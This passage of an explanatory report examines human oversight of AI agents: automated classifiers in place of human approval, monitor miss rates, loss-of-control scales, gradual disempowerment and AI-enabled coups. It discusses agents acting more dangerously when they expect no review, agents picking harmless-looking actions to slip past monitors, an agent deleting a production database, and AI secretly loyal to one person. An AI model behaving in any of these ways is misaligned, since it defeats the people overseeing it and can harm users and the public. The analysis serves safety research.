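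Both options were defensible, so the trial does not show that the specialists made mistakes. Someone with no strong preference might reasonably follow a colleague's suggestion. The trial was also small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It means an expert can sign off an analysis, remember making the decisions and sincerely defend them, even though the agent's preferences determined most of them.

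### The irony of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Engineers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to handle whatever the machine cannot. But routine work is how operators maintain their skills and keep track of what the system is doing. As the machine takes over more of it, the operator becomes less prepared for the rare emergency that needs a person.

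A shop owner who repairs the checkout every month knows which file controls payments. After a year of leaving repairs to an agent, the owner may not notice that an edit sends payments to the wrong account. Even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the owner did, the owner has become worse at spotting them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening with AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who mostly approve an agent's requests gradually lose track of the task. They start to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. With less practice, they also lose the skills they need to check more thoroughly.

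This decline could affect the agents themselves. If tired users approve proposals that are confident and easy to skim, and a developer trains a system on those approvals, training will reward those qualities. Users would then examine the proposals even less. This could happen even if the system had no intention to deceive.

Mitchell and colleagues' article is a position paper with no new experiments. They argue that current ways of building and using agents harm oversight, and that developers should treat overseers' needs as seriously as agents' capability. Their evidence comes from other people's research and varies in strength. Decades of research on automation support the claims about bias and inattention, while the evidence that AI users lose skills is newer. It includes an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is only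 weak evidence about supervising an agent. They describe the effect on training only as a potential feedback loop.

Much of the evidence on lost skills concerns people who let AI do their work, whether or not they supervised it closely. The cause may be a lack of practice rather than supervision itself. If so, an accountant who checks an agent's accounts could stay competent by regularly preparing some accounts without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such exercises, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. They also advise against choosing an overseer who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

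One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long and fast-moving job. This difference is real but does not rule out adaptation. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and in which practice with deliberate errors made people better at finding them. Anthropic's experiment cannot settle whether people will adapt, because it measured attention within one session rather than skill over months or years.

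### Does review by another AI count as human oversight?

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Claude Code's classifier "reviews actions instead of you". In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent could read files and edit those in its own project without review, while the classifier reviewed riskier actions such as running commands. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent had to stop and wait for a person.

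AI is also replacing human reviewers of finished code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the team has automated most of the reading. A classifier decides whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person or two, although changes to some parts of the code always require a person. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author of the change. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent.

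These figures are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of AI review, because the agents writing the code may also have improved. They also cover only changes the team decided to reverse, so a security flaw that neither the AI reviewers nor the staff noticed would not appear in them.

AI review is arguably not human oversight. Sterz and colleagues define human oversight as supervision by "at least one natural person". A classifier is not a person and cannot bear moral responsibility. It may also miss the same problems as the agent it reviews, as the AI manager in Anthropic's shop did. If a second AI system approves what the first proposes, people may have less real authority than before, even if there are fewer accidents. The distinction between AI review and human oversight also matters for laws that require oversight by a person.

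The opposite answer is that people can oversee an agent through a classifier, just as they can through a stop button. They can choose its rules, test it and switch it off. The owner could set it to block any change to prices, and it would enforce that decision while the owner slept. People can also improve the classifier. After Apollo Research spent two weeks testing it with artificial attacks, Anthropic reduced its miss rate on such attacks from 12 to 7 percent. Sterz and colleagues also accept that software can help overseers by selecting the cases they need to examine.

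The people who set up the classifier partly determine whose decisions it enforces. In Anthropic's March tests, a quick first filter missed 6.6 percent of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding a second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. People at Anthropic chose that trade-off, and a shop owner might have preferred more interruptions and fewer misses.

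The classifier also has to infer what the user wants. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" code as permission to overwrite the shared record of changes. A user who was paying attention would know that they had not agreed to this.

Whether oversight is human and whether it is effective are therefore separate questions. A tester who approves the 60th prompt without reading it provides only nominal human oversight. A classifier that blocks the same command prevents the harm, but no person has judged that action. The classifier becomes part of effective human oversight only if someone regularly reviews what it allows as well as what it blocks, and has the power to change its rules. If no rule prohibits switching to a worse supplier, an owner who sees only the blocked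 actions would never learn that the agent had done so.

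## How reduced oversight changes the size of the risk

The risk that reduced oversight adds depends on how often an agent goes wrong, how many of its mistakes someone would have caught, and how much damage each mistake does. A simple formula combines these:

expected harm per year = actions per year × share that are dangerous × share of dangerous actions that reviewers miss × average damage per missed action

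Suppose the shop owner's agents take 1,000 actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. They would then take 36.5 dangerous actions a year. The catch rates, 13.6 percent for a person and 89 percent for Claude Code's classifier, come from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. The last row of the table shows the result if either reviewer can block an action.

| Reviewer | Share of dangerous actions missed | Missed per year |
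|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 percent | 36.5 |
| A person | 86.4 percent | 31.5 |
| The classifier | 11.0 percent | 4.0 |
| Both | 10.4 percent | 3.8 |

If each missed action costs $1,000, the owner loses about $31,500 a year with a person reviewing and $4,000 with the classifier. The rate of dangerous actions is invented. At 1 in 1,000, every number in the last column would be ten times as high, but the classifier would still miss about an eighth as many dangerous actions as the person.

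A person checking the classifier's decisions would find the work tedious, because only roughly one block in 46 would stop a dangerous action. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, it would block about 1,460 harmless actions a year in this example, along with about 32 dangerous ones.

### Shared blind spots

In the experiment, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both reviewers, which corresponds to 3.8 dangerous actions a year. If the reviewers' mistakes had been independent, 9.5 percent of commands (0.864 × 0.110) would have got past both, or about 3.5 dangerous actions a year. Shared blind spots therefore let through about one more dangerous action every three years. This costs the owner about $340 a year if a missed action does $1,000 of damage, and $340,000 a year if it does $1 million.

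Shared blind spots limit what extra reviewers can add, as they do when copies of one model check one another, and this limit matters more when each mistake is expensive. Suppose the owner wants to keep the expected loss below $10,000 a year. If a missed action costs $1,000, the classifier alone is enough. If it costs $1 million, the owner can accept only one missed action per century. Four independent checks, each as good as the classifier, would meet that target, missing about 0.005 actions a year (36.5 × 0.11⁴). But if 2 percent of dangerous actions get past every check, the owner will miss about 0.7 a year however many checks are added, for an expected annual loss of about $730,000.

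A different kind of protection then helps more than another similar reviewer. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords to outsiders, even if the user asks. This guards against mistaken consent, but only if the classifier recognises what the command does. A backup stored elsewhere would help the owner recover deleted data even if every reviewer had been fooled.

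### When more work cancels out better review

The person misses dangerous actions at about 7.8 times the classifier's rate. If the owner switches to the classifier and then lets the agents take 7.8 times as many actions, the expected harm returns to its old level.

An increase of that size is possible because an agent that needs approval can work only while someone is there to give it, perhaps eight hours a day. With a classifier, it can work around the clock, which triples its actions, and the owner can run three agents instead of one, which triples them again. About 36 dangerous actions a year would then get through, almost as many as if the owner had kept the original workload and removed all review. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro already runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning.

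Anthropic has measured a much smaller increase, about 25 percent more code changes. If dangerous actions rose by the same proportion, the number missed would go from 4.0 to 5.0 a year. But one code change can involve many actions, and an owner who trusts the classifier may give the agents wider access. If the number of actions doubled and the average damage quadrupled, the classifier's advantage would be gone.

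Nine times as many actions could also produce nine times as much useful work, in which case the harm per finished job would still be far lower than with human approval. Harm per job is probably the better measure for small, repairable mistakes, but total harm matters more for mistakes that could close the shop.

### What the formula leaves out

A reviewer can catch most dangerous actions and still prevent little of the damage if the ones missed are the most severe. Suppose 99 of 100 dangerous actions would cost $100 each and the other would cost $1 million. A reviewer who catches 90 of the $100 actions but misses the $1 million one prevents less than 1 percent of the damage, while catching only the $1 million action would prevent 99 percent.

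Anthropic's experiment counted all dangerous commands equally, but its comparison of real sessions graded severity. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action on the user's own files, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Auto mode did better than manual approval at every level tested, which is some reassurance that the classifier catches more than minor mistakes.

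**Irreversibility.** An expected loss of $10,000 a year could mean ten losses of $1,000 every year or a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 million. The shop could absorb the small losses, but the large one might bankrupt it, and no later savings would help. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that financial firms rate agents partly by the maximum harm they could do. The scale runs from 1, for an agent that only looks up information, to 10, for one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. Such a score is crude, but it accounts for rare, severe losses that an average can hide.

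Many mistakes keep causing damage until someone stops them, so the loss depends on how soon someone notices. If an agent issues wrong refunds at $50 a minute, an owner who notices after ten minutes loses $500, while one who reads the log eight hours later has lost $24,000. Other mistakes do their damage before anyone can react, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and only a check before the action can help. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and from deleting training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors.

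**Behaviour under observation.** The formula uses the same rate of dangerous actions whether or not anyone is watching the agent. Suppose instead, again with invented rates, that the agent takes 1 dangerous action in 10,000 when it expects review and 5 in 10,000 when it does not. Removing a human reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of dangerous actions would then raise the number missed from 31.5 to 182.5 a year. Most of that increase would occur because the agent no longer expected review. Since models often recognise tests, a developer could measure the lower rate and wrongly assume that it applies everywhere.

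The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, but an agent that wanted to avoid detection would also choose actions that look harmless. Apollo Research's artificial attacks on the classifier were closer to that case. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

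### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues propose a way to limit loss of control without first settling which abilities are dangerous. Their framework covers three things people can decide about a system: its deployment context (where and for what purpose they use it), its affordances and its permissions. These correspond roughly to parts of the formula. Deployment context largely determines how much damage an action can do, affordances determine which dangerous actions are possible, and permissions determine how many of those actions go ahead without review.

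They consider a deployment context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure could quickly cause others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They recommend working out beforehand how a failure could spread to connected systems, including ordinary software. They would refuse deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

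They advise listing everything each affordance makes possible, as well as its intended use. An agent that can open accounts with a cloud provider, for instance, might also give itself more computing power or wider access. For permissions, they recommend the principle of least privilege, a standard computer security rule that a system should get only the authorisations its task requires. People should also weigh the benefit of each permission against the oversight they lose by granting it.

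The shop owner's agent can publish a checkout page without being able to delete the customer database. If deleting the database is the one action in a hundred that would cost $1 million, removing that ability prevents 99 percent of the damage in the earlier example, even if nobody reviews the agent's work.

Automatic limits can also contain a failure when people are too slow to stop it. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest that firms keep a live map of which agents rely on which others, and automatically block every agent that depends on a failed one. In their simulation of 17 agents, when one agent failed, the system blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. A real firm would get the same protection only if its map were complete.

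The main weakness of Apollo's framework is that strict limits make agents less useful. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to push people to grant agents wider access in riskier settings, and they think more advanced systems might find ways around the limits. They predict that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough ability and access to cause a disaster if it malfunctions or pursues the wrong goals. They argue that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control.

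That conclusion depends on whether the yearly chance of losing control falls over time. If it stayed at 1 percent, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If better safeguards halved that chance each year, starting from 1 percent, the total chance would never exceed about 2 percent. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the yearly chance. Their argument is a good reason to keep improving safeguards after they first seem adequate, but weak evidence that disaster is likely.

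### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues also separate minor failures of control from disasters. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI loss of control, 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They compared these scenarios by severity (how many people the event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

| Degree | Harm | Example |
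|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain, below about $1.4 billion | Operator buys something its user did not ask for |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole | Human extinction |

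The lower boundary is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. Eight of the 12 scenarios describe bounded loss of control and four describe extinction. Stix and colleagues do not count a deviation as loss of control, though they accept that it may be an early warning. On their scale, the PocketOS deletion and the unsanctioned actions in the UK cyber tests were deviations.

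The scale helps distinguish a deleted database from a collapsed power grid. It is less useful for judging oversight, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure both severity and persistence. An agent that wasted a few thousand dollars while resisting every attempt to stop it would count as a deviation, but one that people stopped within a minute would be above the boundary if it caused a $2 billion loss. The first case might be stronger evidence that people cannot control such systems.

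### What 272 experts expect

Nobody can count catastrophes caused by autonomous agents, so estimates of their probability depend on judgment. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. For each of 24 risks they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

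They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

On average, experts in the study gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities under business as usual and a 12 percent chance with mitigations. This category covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception or cyber-offence, that could cause mass harm through misuse, malfunction or the wrong goals. Because it includes deliberate misuse by people, the 21.5 percent figure is not an estimate of how likely agents are to escape control.

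Loss of human agency is closer to the displacement of human judgment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, defines it as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from this risk at 5 to 10 percent with mitigations. It was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

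Overreliance on AI, a related risk, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th by severity. Many experts may expect it to be widespread without expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues produced these percentages by averaging experts' beliefs about events with no comparable history, not by counting events, as one would for a crash rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 21.5 percent estimate, 16.9 to 26.4, reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not measure how accurate such experts are.

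An average can also hide disagreement. If eight of ten experts gave a 2 percent chance and two gave 99 percent, the average would be 21.4 percent, though none of them gave an estimate close to that. The experts in the study did differ sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

These estimates may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered for the study, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Estimates also depend on the definition of catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, instead of 1 million deaths or $100 billion, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. However, the experts answered before the rapid progress of 2026, which might have raised their estimates.

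The drop from 21.5 to 12 percent is also a poor measure of what human oversight is worth. The description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined strict testing laws and another better monitoring of agents. Even if 21.5 percent were ten times too high, a chance of about 2 percent in five years would still be large for harm on this scale.

### The case against full autonomy

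Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. They compare several levels of autonomy and consider how each affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They see real benefits in agents that leave people some control, but conclude that full autonomy adds too little benefit to justify the added danger.

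In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People compared the warning with other systems and realised that it was false. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

This is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible actions, because even a modest chance of noticing a false alarm is worth a few minutes' delay. It is less convincing for routine decisions, where a human reviewer may make things worse.

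*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

Whether people and AI were more accurate together than alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. This is likely because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

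These findings are good evidence against having a person make every final decision, but much weaker evidence against letting people stop a system, since the experiments mostly measured average accuracy on ordinary tasks and could not include a rare disaster. The experiments also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier.

In Anthropic's experiment, if either the tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands (about 90 percent). If the tester had the last word and decided in the same way, they would stop only 143 (about 14 percent). A classifier's warning might make the tester more careful, but letting people block commands is clearly safer here than letting them overrule a block.

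### Fewer common harms, more extreme ones?

Driverless cars are among the best evidence that less human control can make common harms rarer. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if the true reduction were half as large, requiring a human driver would lead to many more injuries.

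Waymo's cars drive within limits that people set and do not write their own software, so they are not fully autonomous in the sense that Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues oppose. Waymo's record therefore supports removing the driver from a narrow, well-tested task, but it is much weaker support for giving a general agent open-ended access.

The same cars have also failed in ways that human drivers would be less likely to share. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. A fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet, whereas confusion is usually limited to one human driver. The company can also use that software to correct every car, although Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety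 Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

A good safety record is weak evidence about disasters too rare to have happened yet. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. For an event that has never happened in 270 million miles of driving, the limit is one per 90 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would still have about 11 such events annually.

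Less human control could reduce common harms and still increase the expected harm overall. Suppose the staff of a chemical plant cause 40 small accidents a year at $1,000 each. An agent that replaces them causes only eight, but adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion explosion. Small accidents would then cost $8,000 a year instead of $40,000, but the risk of an explosion would add an expected $100,000 a year. There is a 99.9 percent chance that no explosion would happen in the first ten years, and the agent would then have a record of 80 percent fewer accidents than the staff.

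Extreme harm can also become more likely while the average harm stays the same. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1 percent chance of losing their data each year. If they use unrelated systems, about ten lose their data in a typical year. If they all rely on one agent with the same fault, all 1,000 lose their data about once in 100 years, and none do in the other years. Insurers and data recovery firms could cope with ten failures much more easily than with 1,000 at once.

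Removing people from decisions can prevent some disasters, because people cause disasters too. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems, for example, prevent some collisions that pilots would react to too slowly. The effect on risk depends largely on the worst thing the system could do and how many copies could do it together. One driverless car can injure only the people in and around it, but an agent that controls a regional power grid could harm millions of people with a single mistake. A low rate of small errors would therefore be a poor reason to remove the operators who could disconnect the agent.

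## Could people lose control by handing decisions over?

A utility might hand control of a regional power grid to an AI agent because the agent runs it better than human operators did. Banks, hospitals and ministries could hand over decisions for equally good reasons. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many such choices could together leave people with almost no influence over the economy, culture or government. They say this could happen through deliberate delegation and habit, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They think the loss could be permanent and might lead to human extinction.

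### From better decisions to lost influence

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* outlines an argument in which AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand them most decisions where competence matters. The systems can also manipulate situations to take over decisions that nobody gave them. Once AI makes most decisions, people lose control of the future, which then turns out badly by human standards. AI that was only cheaper or faster than people might have the same effect.

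AI Impacts also objects that people already own software far better than they are at some tasks, and it has not disempowered them. A navigation app may choose every turn, but the driver still chooses the destination. People have also long relied on doctors, lawyers and companies for decisions they could not make well themselves. The number of decisions a system makes is therefore a poor measure of how much influence people have lost.

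Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how people could lose the choice of destination too. Their argument comes down to five steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including making decisions.
2. Competition penalises organisations that keep people in charge of decisions.
3. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
4. As that need falls, people's influence falls.
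5. The loss is hard to reverse.

Agents can already finish a week's work when a computer can check the result, but an agent managing a café in Stockholm still loses money. AI may well improve at management too, but the argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly every kind of work, because an economy that depended on human nurses and builders would still need people.

### Does competition force people to delegate?

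*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the handover might begin. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI trading system outperforms human traders, so rival firms adopt AI too. Nothing seems wrong, because the first firms to adopt AI gain power. Later, a company's board overrules its AI on strategy, and the share price collapses because the AI's plan was much better.

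Where profit margins are thin, a small advantage can be decisive. Suppose two shops each sell $1 million of goods a year at a cost of $970,000. One lets an agent make its decisions, which cuts its costs by 5 percent. It can then lower its prices by 4 percent and, while selling the same quantity, make a profit of $38,500 instead of $30,000. If the other shop matches those prices, it loses $10,000 a year.

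Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have other advantages over human workers. A company can copy an AI system quickly, but training a human expert takes years, and minimum wages and social security contributions apply only to humans. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make AI even more necessary.

Keeping a person in each team may not be enough to preserve human influence. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but reflect human values less well in their work, important work could drift away from those values even while people still take part in it.

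A society could reserve some decisions for people. If a law made both shops keep a human in charge of prices, neither would gain by dropping the human. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such limits will mostly be stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that do not.

This reply is strongest for fast, routine decisions, such as trades or stock orders. Choosing a company's aims takes a few meetings a year, so leaving that choice to people slows the company very little. Competition is therefore a weaker reason to hand over this choice than to hand over daily operations, although the people choosing may still depend on AI for their information.

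### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the implicit influence people have through work and spending matters more. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and the customer has money mainly because someone pays for their work too. Wages and other pay for labour have made up around 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people this influence as customers.

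Governments also need people to pay taxes, apply the law, and serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. An AI system that did these jobs would remove part of that incentive.

The closest existing comparison is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of its citizens' taxes. Such a state can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, warns that a state living on taxes from AI would similarly lose its reason to look after its people. But it exaggerates when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia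 is a high-income country, though its citizens have little say in how the state uses its wealth.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it became a major oil producer, and it has remained democratic. It also kept taxing its citizens and still needed their work. Oil states are therefore reasonable evidence that a government can more easily ignore people it does not need, but not that it always will. They may also understate the danger from AI, since even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

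The argument about culture is similar. Harmful ideologies have usually had limits, because communities that adopted the worst ones did badly and the ideas died out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how much it harmed its human followers.

### Can owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who own the capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the wages and give the money to people. These are good reasons to doubt that all humans would become poor. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the essay predicts that economic power will concentrate in that group.

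People who own wealth now may not get a share of the wealth created later. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. He also mentions kings, who went from absolute rulers to figureheads. The aristocrats are the better example, because England's kings did not lose power only by delegating it. Their opponents also fought a civil war, executed Charles I and overthrew James II.

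*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article that discusses companies run by AI, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the gains, especially to people who lose their jobs.

Redistribution could make people richer but more dependent on the state. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and receives another $5,000 from the state. If the state stops paying, the worker loses 11 percent of their income. Someone who lives on a state payment of $60,000 is better off until the payments stop, and then loses their entire income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, which may have less reason to serve its citizens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that although voters limit a government by threatening to remove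 it, the government can also limit them, for example by restricting free speech.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the paper's co-authors, compares such answers to a shell game. People expect the state to fix the economy, culture to protect the state, and the economy or the state to fix culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture may all weaken together because they depend less on people. This is a fair warning against assuming another institution will help, but it does not show that all of them will fail. Institutions that start in good condition could also strengthen one another.

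*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. It also points out that societies rarely unite to exploit a lone individual, even though that person has almost no bargaining power against them. AI systems in China and America seem similarly unlikely to unite against humans, and if many people own AI, they can keep one another in check.

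However, the argument for gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to unite, because each company and government could replace people for its own reasons. It assumes only that people have influence to lose, not that they control everything today. The post's stronger objection is that ownership could become widely shared, but current ownership is not very encouraging. According to figures cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections in 2025.

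### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

AI could also strengthen human judgment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that truthful, aligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue the goals people intend, would warn leaders who were about to lose power. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people might be able to agree on limits. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

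*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* raises the question of whose goals such an AI would pursue. Powerful companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, and competition will already have shaped those organisations' goals. An AI that served a ministry faithfully might do little for a citizen in a dispute with that ministry. Kulveit and colleagues support research into AI delegates that would represent individuals. Such delegates might help if ordinary people could afford ones as good as the ministry's.

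Both sides think that most people could lose economic and political power without any AI system seeking it. They disagree mainly about whether the few people at the top would lose power too. The answer affects whether anyone could still change course, but it matters much less to citizens whose votes no longer have any effect.

People might also choose advisers that tell them what they want to hear. In the most convincing version of this scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, and most people prefer systems that play down the long-term risks. Honest advice would be available, but too few people would use it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief, which makes this scenario more plausible.

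### Could people take the decisions back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A large transfer of decisions to AI could therefore be harmful without being permanent. If a city can replace its AI planning system with human planners next year, it has not permanently lost control of planning.

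Some changes would be harder to undo. People who stop doing a job lose the skills they need to resume it, and training replacements could take years. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and stop protests, which would weaken people's last means of forcing a change.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people might live well, but AI would make most economic decisions and people's share of influence would shrink. In the absolute form, people could struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Moving from relative to absolute disempowerment would probably take a long time and would give people an increasingly strong reason to resist. The paper therefore suggests that society can respond to many of these problems as they appear.

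Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using their wealth to weaken regulation, but omit feedback that slows it. People organise, governments change course, and fear of a technology that has not yet arrived can change how society uses it. In Jedlička's view, the scenarios wrongly describe a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition.

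This criticism identifies a real gap, because Kulveit and colleagues mostly explain why resistance might fail and say little about when it would succeed. Still, resistance need not lead to a good outcome. Jedlička expects that it could cause serious conflict, and a government might respond by taking more power for itself.

There is no tested model of these forces, so estimates of the risk are little more than personal judgment. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. There is better evidence for the earlier steps in the argument, that competition encourages delegation and that institutions respond to people they need, than for the claim that the loss of control would be irreversible.

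Early measurements could reduce the uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and whether elections still affect policy. As a test, a company could also take back one class of decisions from AI for a month and record what goes wrong.

### A ruler who needs fewer people

People could also lose control to other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to help. AI that could do all their jobs would remove this limit and leave decisions to far fewer people.

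They describe three conditions that would make such a coup easier:

- Singular loyalty: a leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve the public but secretly serve someone else. A company's chief executive could order AI workers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military systems.

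To estimate how large an AI workforce could be, they assume that the biggest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computation as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. The range is so wide that it mainly shows the workforce could be very large. The estimate also leaves out robots, which a ruler would need to replace soldiers.

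The argument assumes abilities that AI does not yet have, including better performance than top human experts in weapons development and political strategy. It applies whether or not researchers solve alignment, because an AI that faithfully follows its user's goals could be very useful to a user who wants to overthrow a government. This danger is different from that of an agent acting without permission.

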